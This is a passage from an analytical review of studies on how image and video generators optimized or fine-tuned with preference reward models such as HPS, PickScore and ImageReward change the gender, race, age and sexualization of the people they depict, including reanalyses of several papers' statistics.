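Two results suggest that the overlap didn't produce the main finding. ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, yet optimizing for it still turned 76.1 percent of non-White people White. PickScore has the same foundation as HPS but gave very different results. The apparent shift away from White people under LAION-Aesthetics is less certain, because its standard version uses the same CLIP model as the classifier.

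The classifier could also mistake a change in lighting or skin texture for a change in race. It compares whole scenes, such as a cook in a kitchen, with portraits, and Abdel Magid and colleagues don't mention cropping the scenes to the face. Brighter light or smoother skin could bring a picture closer to the White portraits even if a viewer would see the same person. This is a particular concern with HPS because HPSv2.1 is known to give glossy, over-smooth images high scores. The published examples do show people who have visibly changed, but a few examples can't establish the error rate, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. Having viewers label a few hundred of the pictures, without telling them which came before optimization, would show how many changes are real.

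### Changes in gender

ImageReward had the largest effect on gender. Optimizing for it turned 38.6 percent of images of women into images of men and only 9.6 percent of images of men into images of women, which lowered the share of women from 48.5 to about 35 percent. When Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the reward, the share stayed at 48 percent, so this drop depends on the direction of the reward.

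| Reward | Women who became men | Men who became women | Share of women afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 38.6% | 9.6% | 35% |
| CLIP | 25.8% | 13.4% | 43% |
| HPS | 16.2% | 12.6% | 47% |
| PickScore | 11.1% | 11.9% | 49% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 8.3% | 6.4% | 48% |
| Incompression | 8.8% | 3.1% | 46% |

HPS changed the gender of many of the people depicted, but the changes nearly canceled out. The control lowered the share of women slightly more than HPS did, so these results give no sign that HPS shifts images toward men overall.

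These figures combine all 15 occupations, from nurse to firefighter, so they can't show whether the changes followed stereotypes. The prompts also may not have been neutral. For 8 of the occupations, the template has a slot for "his" or "her", as in a chef cooking in "her" kitchen, and the supplement doesn't explain what filled the slot during optimization. If the pronouns stayed in, they probably made images of women less likely to turn into images of men, so the true effect of ImageReward could be larger.

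### Sexualized pictures of women

Optimizing for PickScore had little effect on the share of women, but it made pictures of them more sexual. In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-body photos that named a gender, often with a race and an everyday activity, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An image classifier then rated each picture's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high. Optimizing for PickScore raised the proportion of pictures rated above neutral by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, which the paper reports as "19%" and "7%". The largest average increase, 25 points, came from using PickScore with PixArt-α.

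The classifier might be quicker to flag a woman than a man in similar clothes, so the paper also measures how much of the visible person is bare skin, excluding the face. This share also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some of the paper's examples, people lose clothing or move into sexualized poses during optimization, though the prompts called for neither.

The prompts specified gender, so the test doesn't measure how often each group appears. It shows that a reward can make depictions of women more sexualized without changing how many women appear. The explicit images in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, are a plausible cause. Nobody has shown this directly, for example by retraining PickScore without those images.

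### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues started from ordinary random noise, so the objection about fragile noise doesn't apply. They gave the same three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized 5,000 images per generator for 20 rounds, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. On PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. On SDXL-Turbo, which had not followed the prompt well before optimization, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

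The prompt explicitly asked for less attractive faces, and HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so in principle it should have given such faces higher scores. Instead, the average score on PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces came to match the prompt less well. HPSv2.1 seems to have given more weight to attractiveness than to what the prompt asked for.

Part of the rise may come from better image quality. One-step generators can produce misshapen eyes or skin, and a predictor trained on photographs of real people might rate a face as more attractive once these flaws are fixed. A control reward such as Incompression, or ratings from people, would help show how much of the rise comes from image quality, but Mannering and colleagues report neither for these images.

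They also ran PixArt-α for 50 rounds on 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face, and an attractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three, even when the prompt already asked for an attractive face. This makes it less likely that optimization was only overriding an unusual request and restoring the generator's ordinary face.

Among these 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all of those that changed became younger. Younger, more attractive faces would mean less variety within groups. The gender changes raised the share of women by about 19 percentage points, which makes the mix less even only if women made up more than about 40 percent of the faces at the start.

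The shift toward women also differs from the nearly balanced changes under HPS in the occupation pictures. Different prompts are a more likely explanation than different versions of HPS, since Eyring and colleagues use HPSv2.1 in their code and the other team probably used the same version. A preference for feminine features can affect the score more in a close-up of a face than in a picture of a firefighter beside a truck.

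The classifier labeled all 300 faces as White both before and after optimization, so the experiment couldn't show whether HPSv2.1 changes people of other races to White. The result also shows that some generators produce little racial variety even before optimization. If PixArt-α generates almost only White faces from a neutral prompt, even optimization that strongly favored White people would barely change the share of each racial group.

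## Depictions of people before and after fine-tuning

Noise optimization doesn't change a generator's weights, so it can't show what training does to them. The obvious test is to give a model the same neutral prompts before and after preference fine-tuning and count who appears. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a text-to-image generator tuned on human preferences with DPO or GRPO. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the people in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures before and after GRPO training, but that training rewarded demographic balance, not human preference.

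The available evidence is less direct. Researchers have tuned two image models and tracked how the faces changed, compared how alike faces became under several training methods, and counted the perceived genders and ethnicities of people in videos from tuned generators.

Comparing the people a model depicts before and after fine-tuning requires using the same prompts both times, because the mix of people depends heavily on the prompts. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX.1 dev depicts 91 percent women on 50 prompts sampled from one set and 65 percent men on 200 prompts about occupations. If tuning made women slightly more common everywhere, the first set of pictures would become more uniform and the second more balanced. A result from one set of prompts therefore can't show whether a model depicts people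 more uniformly overall.

### Younger and more attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two models for three epochs each. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp to raise its HPSv2.1 score, using prompts from the datasets behind the HPS models. They also used DRaFT and PickScore to fine-tune a diffusion model trained only on celebrity portraits. PickScore scored every face against the same caption. After each epoch, the researchers generated 5,000 images and used their own predictor to estimate the attractiveness of the faces on a scale from 0 to 1.

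Average predicted attractiveness trended upward in both runs. The test prompts for Stable Diffusion described a person's gender, age, smile, glasses and hair but not their attractiveness, so tuning changed a trait the prompts hadn't specified. Because the prompts specified gender and age, this run can't show whether tuning changed how often each gender or age group appeared, but it does suggest that tuning changed how people within a group looked.

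The spread of predicted attractiveness also fell, which could mean that faces became more alike, though Mannering and colleagues point out that part of the fall comes from scores approaching the top of the scale. A predictor like theirs typically computes an unbounded number and then compresses it into the range from 0 to 1. If two faces have underlying values of 0 and 1, their scores are 0.50 and 0.73. If tuning adds 3 to both values, the scores become 0.95 and 0.98, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.03 although the underlying difference is the same. Reporting the spread before compression would show how much of the fall is real.

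Even a real fall would be limited evidence of uniformity, because two equally attractive faces can look nothing alike. Measuring facial similarity would be a better test.

The researchers also used the portrait model to generate 1,000 faces from the same random seeds before and after tuning, and labeled their age, gender and race with a classifier trained on FairFace. Faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. Using the same seeds is a good design because it shows how each face changed and rules out different starting noise as the reason the two samples differ.

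Faces can change race in either direction, though, so these changes don't necessarily alter the overall mix. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 faces start out White. If half of the other 200 become White and an eighth of the 800 stop being White, 100 faces move each way and the White share stays the same. Mannering and colleagues describe an overall shift toward lighter-skinned faces in their experiments, so the changes probably didn't cancel out. For race, the evidence comes only from the portrait model, because every face in their noise-optimization test was classified as White from the start.

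PickScore had a different effect when Abdel Magid and colleagues used it for noise optimization. The White share fell from 62 to 54 percent, and the share of women barely changed. The other experiment used the same reward but changed the generator's weights instead of the noise. The generators were also trained on different images, and PickScore scored workplace scenes in one experiment and close-ups of faces in the other. So a reward model's effect on who appears depends on the generator and the prompt.

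DRaFT changed people's apparent gender and race even though the version used here traces the reward back only through the last sampling step, which mostly affects fine detail. This can happen because all the steps share the same weights. An adjustment that makes skin smoother in the last step can also change what the model does in the first step, which may result in a different person's face.

Neither run had a control, such as the same amount of training with a reward that does not depend on faces. The example pictures also have fewer artifacts after tuning, so better image quality may explain part of the rise in predicted attractiveness. The direction of the change is still credible because it matches what the same reward models score highly in edited portraits. It is much less clear how strongly an ordinary training run would change people in ordinary scenes, since one of the two models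 can generate only faces.

### Whether different people get different faces

Chen and colleagues, whose work on collapse showed that HPSv2.1 gives glossy images higher scores, measured facial similarity directly. They tuned FLUX.1 dev with several methods, including two kinds of GRPO, and tested the tuned models on 800 prompts for people with varied, explicitly stated attributes. Their identity score uses a face-recognition network, and a lower score means more distinct faces.

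The table also includes their measurements of the tuned model's HPSv2.1 score, which shows how far training raised the reward, and its performance on GenEval, an automated test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. SRPO is a method that traces the reward back through the generator instead of learning by trial and error.

| Model | Reward | Identity score (lower is more distinct) | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval |
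| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 dev, untuned | none | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.343 | 0.636 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.310 | 0.659 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, both GRPO methods made faces more alike, Flow-GRPO the most. In the published examples, both produce nearly identical faces for prompts that ask for different people. SRPO made faces slightly more distinct, but it ended with a lower HPSv2.1 score than the untuned model, so its result is weak evidence of what happens when training raises that reward.

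With CLIP added to the reward, both GRPO methods produced faces at least as distinct as the untuned model's. Their HPSv2.1 scores still rose, though by less. These results are good evidence that preference tuning doesn't have to make faces more alike. They also raise doubts about what the identity score measured in the runs without CLIP.

Since the prompts ask for different people, a model can produce similar faces by ignoring them. The two GRPO runs on HPSv2.1 alone lost a lot of accuracy on GenEval, and in the examples they also ignored requests for dim lighting or black-and-white pictures. When CLIP was added to the reward, Flow-GRPO recovered most of its accuracy and its faces became distinct again. So the similar faces may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. With a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", however, a model could follow the prompt fully and still give every doctor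 the same face. Prompt-following also can't be the whole explanation, because DanceGRPO's faces improved more than Flow-GRPO's relative to the untuned model while its accuracy recovered less. The weaker influence of HPSv2.1 in the combined reward probably helped too.

The scores come without margins of error, so small differences such as 0.280 against 0.276 mean little. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shows examples in which the starting model, FLUX.1 dev, repeats similar-looking people within a single image and across six random seeds. The model's release documents don't specify whether it had already gone through preference tuning, so some narrowing may have happened before the first measurement. The identity score also doesn't measure which kinds of people became more or less common, because a hundred distinct faces could all belong to young White women.

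### Three rewards applied to one video generator

*From Preferences to Prejudice* provides the fullest before-and-after count, for a video generator. Researchers tuned the generator separately with each of three reward models, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The results bear on image generators too, because developers use the same reward models for images, and the models score a video by its individual frames.

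The base model was a fast version of VideoCrafter-2 made by distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many. The researchers trained it for 200 steps on the reward together with the ordinary training loss, using clips from the WebVid-10M collection. This method optimizes the reward directly, as DRaFT does, and GRPO or DPO might produce different shifts.

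They tested each model on the 42 activities from their other analyses. One set of 42 prompts described only "a person" doing the activity. A second set of 294 added one of seven ethnic labels but did not specify gender. Each model made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models labeled gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. The team took each labeler's majority label across frames, then the majority across the three labelers.

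To measure gender, the team used the second set of prompts and calculated

$$G = \frac{N_{\text{men}} - N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}} + N_{\text{women}}}$$

for each combination of activity and ethnicity, then averaged the results. The score is 1 if every video shows a man, 0 if the split is even and −1 if every video shows a woman. The share of men is $(1+G)/2$, so a score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. The last column of the table recalls how each reward scored FLUX's pictures of men relative to women, in standard deviations.

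| Model | Gender score | Share of men | Change in the odds of a man | Reward's gender gap (positive favors men) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.80 | 90% | | |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | multiplied by 2.4 | +0.60 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | divided by 5.8 | −0.10 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | divided by 4.2 | −0.12 |

All three changes are consistent across activities and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). The model already drew mostly men before fine-tuning. HPSv2.0 increased their share, while the other two rewards moved the model much closer to an even split. The score rose for all seven ethnic groups with HPSv2.0, though not significantly for Indian and Middle Eastern people, and fell for all seven with the other two rewards.

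This is the strongest evidence that the choice of reward can determine which way the depicted people change. It isn't conclusive, because the team didn't train the model for the same 200 steps without a reward. The WebVid clips of these activities show slightly more women than men (a gender score of −0.11), so training on them could have contributed to the shift toward women. But the HPSv2.0 run used the same collection and shifted toward men, so the clips can't explain the difference between the runs.

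In all three cases, the shift went in the direction of the reward's gender gap. This would happen by chance one time in eight, so it alone is modest support for predicting the effect of tuning from a test of the reward model. The same team also built two rewards, one to favor men and the other to favor women, and both moved the score as expected.

HPSv2.0's preference for men was about six times as large as HPSv2.1's preference for women, but training on it changed the gender odds much less. The ceiling on the gender score doesn't explain this mismatch, because odds have no ceiling. Units might explain some of it, since the preferences were measured in standard deviations but training used each reward's own scale. The preferences were also measured on still images from FLUX rather than on frames from the video model.

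The results for individual ethnic groups also cast doubt on the predictions. PickScore's scores for FLUX's pictures had suggested that tuning would add many Latinas and perhaps more Indian men. Instead, the share of women rose least for prompts that asked for a Latino person, from about 7 to 14 percent, and most for prompts that asked for an Indian person, from about 7 to 38 percent. The gap between a group's scores for women and men on one generator's images seems to be a poor guide to how tuning will change another generator.

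HPSv2.1 and PickScore both give higher scores to faces with features that people find attractive, and a video model might raise those scores most easily by making faces smoother and more feminine. This could explain a large shift toward women despite a small average gap, even if neither scorer favors women as such. The portrait model tuned on PickScore also produced more feminine faces. Measuring predicted attractiveness in the videos would help test this explanation.

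### What a better average can hide

If every activity had the average mix of men and women, preference tuning would have lowered Simpson's diversity index for gender, where higher values mean a more even mix, from 0.18 to 0.08 with HPSv2.0. It would have raised the index to 0.47 with HPSv2.1 and 0.43 with PickScore.

But pooling different activities can hide an imbalance in each one. The paper plots gender scores for each activity but doesn't report a per-prompt diversity index, so the figures of 0.47 and 0.43 are upper limits.

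The average also can't show whether stereotypes became stronger. Earlier research had linked all 42 activities with particular genders or ethnic groups, so they are suitable for testing this. If tuning added women to videos of baking but not to videos of fishing, the overall score would approach zero while the contrast between the activities grew. Subtracting the average score for activities stereotyped as female from the average for those stereotyped as male, before and after tuning, would measure this contrast. If the difference increased, the model would be separating the genders more by activity, even if men and women appeared equally often overall.

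The labelers had to call everyone a man or a woman, so they couldn't record a loss of people whose gender was ambiguous. The gender labels otherwise appear reliable, since they agreed with most human annotators almost every time in a check of 400 videos. But those annotators were checking whether the video showed what the prompt had asked for, which is easier than labeling people without a hint, so some doubt remains about whether the labels are reliable for prompts that ask only for "a person".

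### Two released pairs of video models

*From Preferences to Prejudice* also compares two published video generators with the models they were built on. InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope tuned on HPSv2.0, had a gender score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for ModelScope. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). T2V-Turbo, a version of VideoCrafter-2, scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for VideoCrafter-2 (p = 0.009). The paper concludes that preference tuning seems to worsen the imbalance.

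The second pair seems to conflict with the controlled experiment on three rewards. T2V-Turbo was trained with HPSv2.1, which moved the score strongly toward women in that experiment, yet it depicts more men than the model it was fine-tuned from. Its training also used two models that score how well a video matches its text, and these may have moved the score toward men.

Distillation probably also contributed to the rise in gender score from 0.76 for VideoCrafter-2 to 0.83 for T2V-Turbo. T2V-Turbo's developers distilled VideoCrafter-2 into a faster model and trained it on the rewards at the same time. The base model in the controlled experiment, a fast version of VideoCrafter-2 distilled without preference rewards, scored 0.80, so more than half of the rise appeared without preference tuning. Comparing only the two released models would therefore overstate the effect of preference tuning.

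Developers often distill image generators too, so the same mistake is possible with them. The right baseline is the distilled model trained without the reward, when it exists.

### Recounting the ethnic groups

To measure ethnicity, the team used the 42 prompts that asked only for "a person", or 420 videos per model. The paper reports a deviation score for each group, which it defines as the group's share minus an even share:

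$$d_g = P_g - \frac{1}{|E|}$$

An even share among seven groups would be 14.3 percent. By these scores, tuning on HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 greatly reduced the dominance of White people, lowering their score from 0.64 to 0.37 and 0.43, respectively. Tuning on PickScore raised it slightly to 0.68.

These scores can't fit the definition. A group that never appears has a share of zero and should score −0.143, the lowest possible value. But the paper reports a score of −0.238 for Black people in the base model's videos, which would mean a share of about −10 percent.

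The figures make sense if the reference is one divided by the number of groups that appeared. Four groups appeared in the base model's videos, so the reference is 0.25 and the White share is 0.6405 + 0.25 = 0.8905, or 374 of 420 videos. This reading also makes the scores of the groups that appear add up to zero, as they must, and makes every share correspond to a whole number of videos. The same holds for the released models. The table gives the recalculated counts and the published Simpson's index, which the team calculated for each activity and then averaged. No model produced videos of Indian or Southeast Asian people.

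| Model | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino | Simpson's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | 407 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.054 |
| InstructVideo | 413 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.027 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 374 | 19 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0.125 |
| T2V-Turbo | 373 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.112 |
| Distilled VideoCrafter-2 (base) | 374 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Base tuned on HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
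| Base tuned on HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Base tuned on PickScore | 371 | 36 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.147 |

The supposed reduction in White dominance mostly disappears in the controlled experiment, where the White share went from 89 percent to 87 percent with HPSv2.0, 93 percent with HPSv2.1 and 88 percent with PickScore. With HPSv2.1 and PickScore, the share moved in the opposite direction from what the deviation scores suggest.

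The scores were misleading because they compare each group's share with a reference that grows as groups disappear. When tuning on HPSv2.1 eliminated two of the four groups, the reference rose from 0.25 to 0.5, so the White score fell even though more of the videos showed White people. If a model showed only White people, their share and the reference would both be 1, so the deviation would be zero, which is the score for perfect balance.

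The paper's significance tests for White people have the same flaw. They show highly significant falls in the White score for HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and T2V-Turbo, even though the number of White people for T2V-Turbo only went from 374 to 373. The tests mostly detected the change in the reference. (The tables with these tests imply slightly different numbers of groups, five in the base model's videos and two, three and five in the fine-tuned models' videos, but the White totals differ by at most two videos.) None of the changes in Simpson's index, which has no such reference, is statistically significant.

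The paper's text also wrongly states that HPSv2.1 improved balance for Black people, when no Black people appeared after that run. The −0.4352 it gives for Latino representation is actually the change in the gender score for Latino people.

The largest change in the share of videos showing White people was an increase of 16 videos with HPSv2.1. This is weak evidence of an increase, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 5 or 6 percent of the time if every video were independent, and it was one of three comparisons.

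The disappearance of smaller groups is more striking. The base model showed a Black or East Asian person in 12 of 420 videos, and neither HPS run showed any. If tuning made no difference and the videos were independent, the chance that all 12 would come from the base model is about 1 in 4,000. The real chance is higher because videos from the same prompt resemble one another, and a single activity might account for several of the 12. Still, tuning on either HPS version seems to have removed people from groups that were already rare. Tuning on PickScore didn't have this effect. Black people went from 5 videos to 8, and Latino people appeared in 3.

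East Asian people became rarer in every comparison, though preference tuning doesn't explain all of the decline. VideoCrafter-2 showed them in 21 videos, while its distilled version, trained without a preference reward, showed them in only 7. T2V-Turbo showed them in 3, so distillation probably caused most of the drop from VideoCrafter-2 to T2V-Turbo.

The HPSv2.0 run also shows why measuring variety for each prompt matters. Pooled across all activities, its videos have a Simpson's index of 0.23, up from 0.20 for the base model, because the number of Middle Eastern people rose from 34 to 56. But the published average over separate activities fell from 0.143 to 0.126. This would happen if the additional Middle Eastern people were concentrated in a few activities, which could be a sign of stereotyping or, with ten videos per activity, just noise.

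All the base models produced videos with little ethnic variety. White people made up 89 percent or more of the people shown, and the index was far below its maximum of 0.857. A small change in these models therefore doesn't imply a small change in an image generator that starts with a more even mix. None of the experiments measured differences in clothes, homes or customs, so they don't show whether tuning makes depictions of different cultures more alike.

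### Steadier identities within a video

In a video, a person's apparent gender or ethnicity may change from one frame to the next. *From Preferences to Prejudice* measures consistency as the percentage of frames whose label matches the video's majority label. The table shows the average percentage and the share of videos in which the label never changed.

| Model | Frames matching, gender | Never changed, gender | Frames matching, ethnicity | Never changed, ethnicity |
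| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 97.6% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 98.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Tuning with each of the three rewards made perceived identities more consistent. The paper interprets this as a way tuning can entrench bias, by making portrayals smoother but more stereotyped. Viewers may find a stereotype more convincing when the person looks consistent, but the study didn't test viewers' reactions.

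Steadiness does not measure how varied or stereotyped the people are. If one video shows the same Black woman throughout and the next shows the same White man, both are perfectly steady. HPSv2.1 made gender steadier while moving the mix of men and women much closer to even. Only the HPSv2.0 run both made gender steadier and strengthened the skew toward men, which the gender score already measures.

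The change in how consistent perceived ethnicity is within a video matters more for the reliability of the other results. In 43 percent of the base model's videos, perceived ethnicity changed at least once. Sometimes the person's appearance may really have changed, but other cases could be labeling errors caused by blurry or distorted faces. If so, a few of the base model's 12 videos labeled as showing Black or East Asian people may have been mislabeled, and tuning would have removed the errors by making faces clearer. Raters who don't know which model made each video could check this by labeling those 12 and a random sample of the tuned models' videos.

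## What comparisons of released image generators show

Because audits of how image generators depict people need only the released models and a list of prompts, they cover more generators, traits and cultures than controlled fine-tuning experiments do. But two released models usually differ in training data, captions, text encoder and much else, so a difference between their pictures could have many causes besides preference tuning.

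### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Strong stereotypes appeared in image generators before preference fine-tuning was common. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with an early version of Stable Diffusion (*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, 2022). By their automated measure, 99 percent of the generated software developers looked White, while 56 percent of software developers in the US were White. LAION-Aesthetics had influenced the model's training data, so human taste may have contributed to the stereotypes, but not through preference tuning.

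In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They wrote prompts for 93 stigmatized identities, such as a person with psoriasis or a homeless person, and a neutral prompt for "a person". Every prompt specified a front-facing photo in daylight against a neutral background, and each model made 50 images per prompt.

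They measured how light each person's skin was and how much it differed from the average for that prompt. They expressed the difference in ΔE, a unit that reflects how people see color. Skin tones that differ by less than 5 ΔE are hard to tell apart.

| Version | Skin lightness, neutral prompt (higher is lighter) | Average ΔE, neutral prompt | Average ΔE, stigmatized identities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
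| 1.5 | 66.8 | 7.98 | 8.17 |
| 2.1 | 58.1 | 8.39 | 8.37 |
| XL | 58.3 | 4.79 | 4.56 |

The average skin tone was darker in Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in 1.5, moving away from the light default that earlier audits had criticized, and skin tones stayed as varied. SDXL kept the darker average, but its skin tones varied about 43 percent less for the neutral prompt.

SDXL also depicted Black people with much darker skin. Their average skin lightness fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7, while the average across all stigmatized identities fell by only 2 points. Skin tones therefore became more uniform within most prompts, and the contrast between Black people and others grew.

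Wilson and colleagues list several changes for SDXL, including a second text encoder, about three times as many parameters as version 1.5, a new autoencoder to improve fine detail, and extra inputs describing image size and cropping. They don't list preference tuning. Users preferred SDXL's pictures to those of version 2.1, but people can like a model's pictures even if its developers never trained it on preferences. SDXL may also follow the request for daylight more consistently, which would make the measured skin tones more alike even if the people aren't.

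Training data is another possible cause. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 SDXL images of "a person" and compared them with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they describe as the model's training data. The people in the SDXL images were less often White than the LAION faces (47 percent versus 63 percent) but more often male (65 percent versus half).

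They conclude that the data can't fully explain SDXL's biases. But they selected LAION images whose captions contained any of the words "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man". The images captioned "person" are probably the most relevant to the prompt, and they may contain a higher proportion of men than the whole sample.

### Younger faces in a newer model

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the much newer 3.5 Medium. They generated 26,400 faces from prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman", with 200 images per model for each combination of trait, race and gender. A neutral set of prompts left out the trait.

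A classifier trained on FairFace estimated younger ages for both men and women in version 3.5 than in 2.1, and the estimated ages varied less. The researchers also noticed that women in the neutral pictures wore make-up more uniformly. The prompts fixed race and gender, so these findings show a loss of variety within groups but can't show whether each group's share of the pictures changed.

The evidence on age consists of charts and visual inspection, with no reported measure of spread. Image quality may account for some of the difference, because version 2.1 makes less realistic faces. If rough skin or distorted features raise the classifier's age estimates, those estimates will overstate both the ages and their variety in version 2.1.

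Doh and colleagues also measured whether neutral faces resembled each model's "attractive" or "unattractive" faces. For a given group, their score is

$$L = \bar d(\text{neutral},\text{unattractive}) - \bar d(\text{neutral},\text{attractive})$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between image features. A positive score means that neutral faces are closer to the attractive ones. With CLIP features, neutral women were closer to the attractive faces in version 3.5, while neutral men were closer to the unattractive ones.

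This score could rise even if the neutral faces stayed the same. Suppose the neutral faces are at a distance of 1 from each reference set, so that $L=0$. If the newer model generates more extreme "unattractive" faces, at a distance of 3 from the neutral ones, $L$ rises to 2. Comparing both models' neutral faces with one fixed set of photographs would avoid this problem.

The researchers attribute the younger faces to stricter selection of training images, which is plausible but untested. Preference tuning could also explain them, since reward models give higher scores to young and attractive faces, but Mannering and colleagues found no mention of it in the release documents for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a sibling of the Medium model. Unless Stability AI used preference tuning without documenting it, the younger faces have another cause.

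The same study shows how classifier errors can distort comparisons between versions. DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, classified 51.1 percent of the neutral women from version 2.1 as women, and 76.5 percent of those from version 3.5. It classified nearly all the men correctly in both. An audit using DeepFace would therefore have reported that the share of women rose from about 26 to 38 percent, although half the prompts asked for women both times. An audit using the FairFace classifier would have reported 49 and 50 percent.

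### Features that people consider ugly

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is hard to get generators to draw features that beauty standards treat as undesirable. The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers say they trained only on images without sexual content. Sixty women in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters per picture.

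Some of the published examples lack features requested in the prompt. The women generated for "narrow lips" have fuller lips, some of the men generated for "deep wrinkles" have no wrinkles, and none of the men generated for "a hooked nose" have one. Raters judged 74 percent of the people to be between 18 and 34, and scored 22 percent of the pictures in the upper half of the scale for nudity or sexualization.

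Ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts were less clear. Dinkar and colleagues report that, contrary to their hypothesis, pictures of women with negatively described features matched best. They also report that negative descriptions produced more sexualized pictures.

These directions may be reversed. The researchers used a function from the statistics package statsmodels that subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but they interpret the differences as if it did the opposite. If their table follows the package's convention, pictures of women from negative prompts matched worst, which would support the hypothesis, and were less sexualized than pictures from neutral prompts. This would also remove the odd finding that positive prompts made women look more "exaggeratedly ugly". Publishing each group's average would show which direction is correct.

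The ratings showed no significant difference between the two models. One of them has no documented preference tuning, so the absence of wrinkles or hooked noses in a model's images is weak evidence that it was preference-tuned. Users can also narrow the results with a negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid. F-Lite's developers suggest phrases such as "disfigured face". Dinkar and colleagues didn't use negative prompts, but other audits do, and their wording could affect which faces appear.

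### Eight generators with the same prompts

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 portraits with four Western and four Chinese models. Each model made 1,000 images from a neutral prompt for "a person" and 1,000 for each of six emotions. The table shows the results for the neutral prompt, with Simpson's diversity index for gender calculated from the published shares.

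| Model | Origin | Women | Under 40 | Black | Simpson's index, gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Proteus 0.3 | Western | 3.0% | 91.6% | 0.9% | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 97.4% | 13.9% | 0.28 |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 0.29 |
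| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 82.1% | 20.1% | 0.22 |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 98.1% | 20.0% | 0.50 |

The models all draw mostly young people, but their other defaults differ greatly. Wei and colleagues conclude that Western and Chinese models have broadly similar biases. For gender, this is true mainly of the averages, with women making up 38 percent of the people drawn by Western models and 47 percent of those drawn by Chinese ones. Proteus and SANA, both Western, have opposite gender defaults that partly cancel out in the Western average.

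Image generators with documented preference tuning don't consistently depict people more uniformly. Alibaba says it used both DPO and GRPO on Qwen-Image, yet 18 percent of the people the model depicted were 40 or older, compared with under 3 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The two models differ in almost every other way too, so this doesn't show that preference tuning increases the share of older people. Wei and colleagues also ran Qwen-Image with add-on weights for facial detail, which could have changed the faces.

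At least one recent model, Wan2.1, is fairly balanced in gender and also draws many Black people. But counting traits separately can hide how rarely some combinations appear. Young Black women made up only 0.6 percent of the people in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures. If race, gender and age were unrelated, the model's overall shares for each trait would predict 2.3 percent. In Wan2.1's pictures, young Black women made up 6.4 percent, which is more than their share of the world population but less than the 9.3 percent predicted in the same way.

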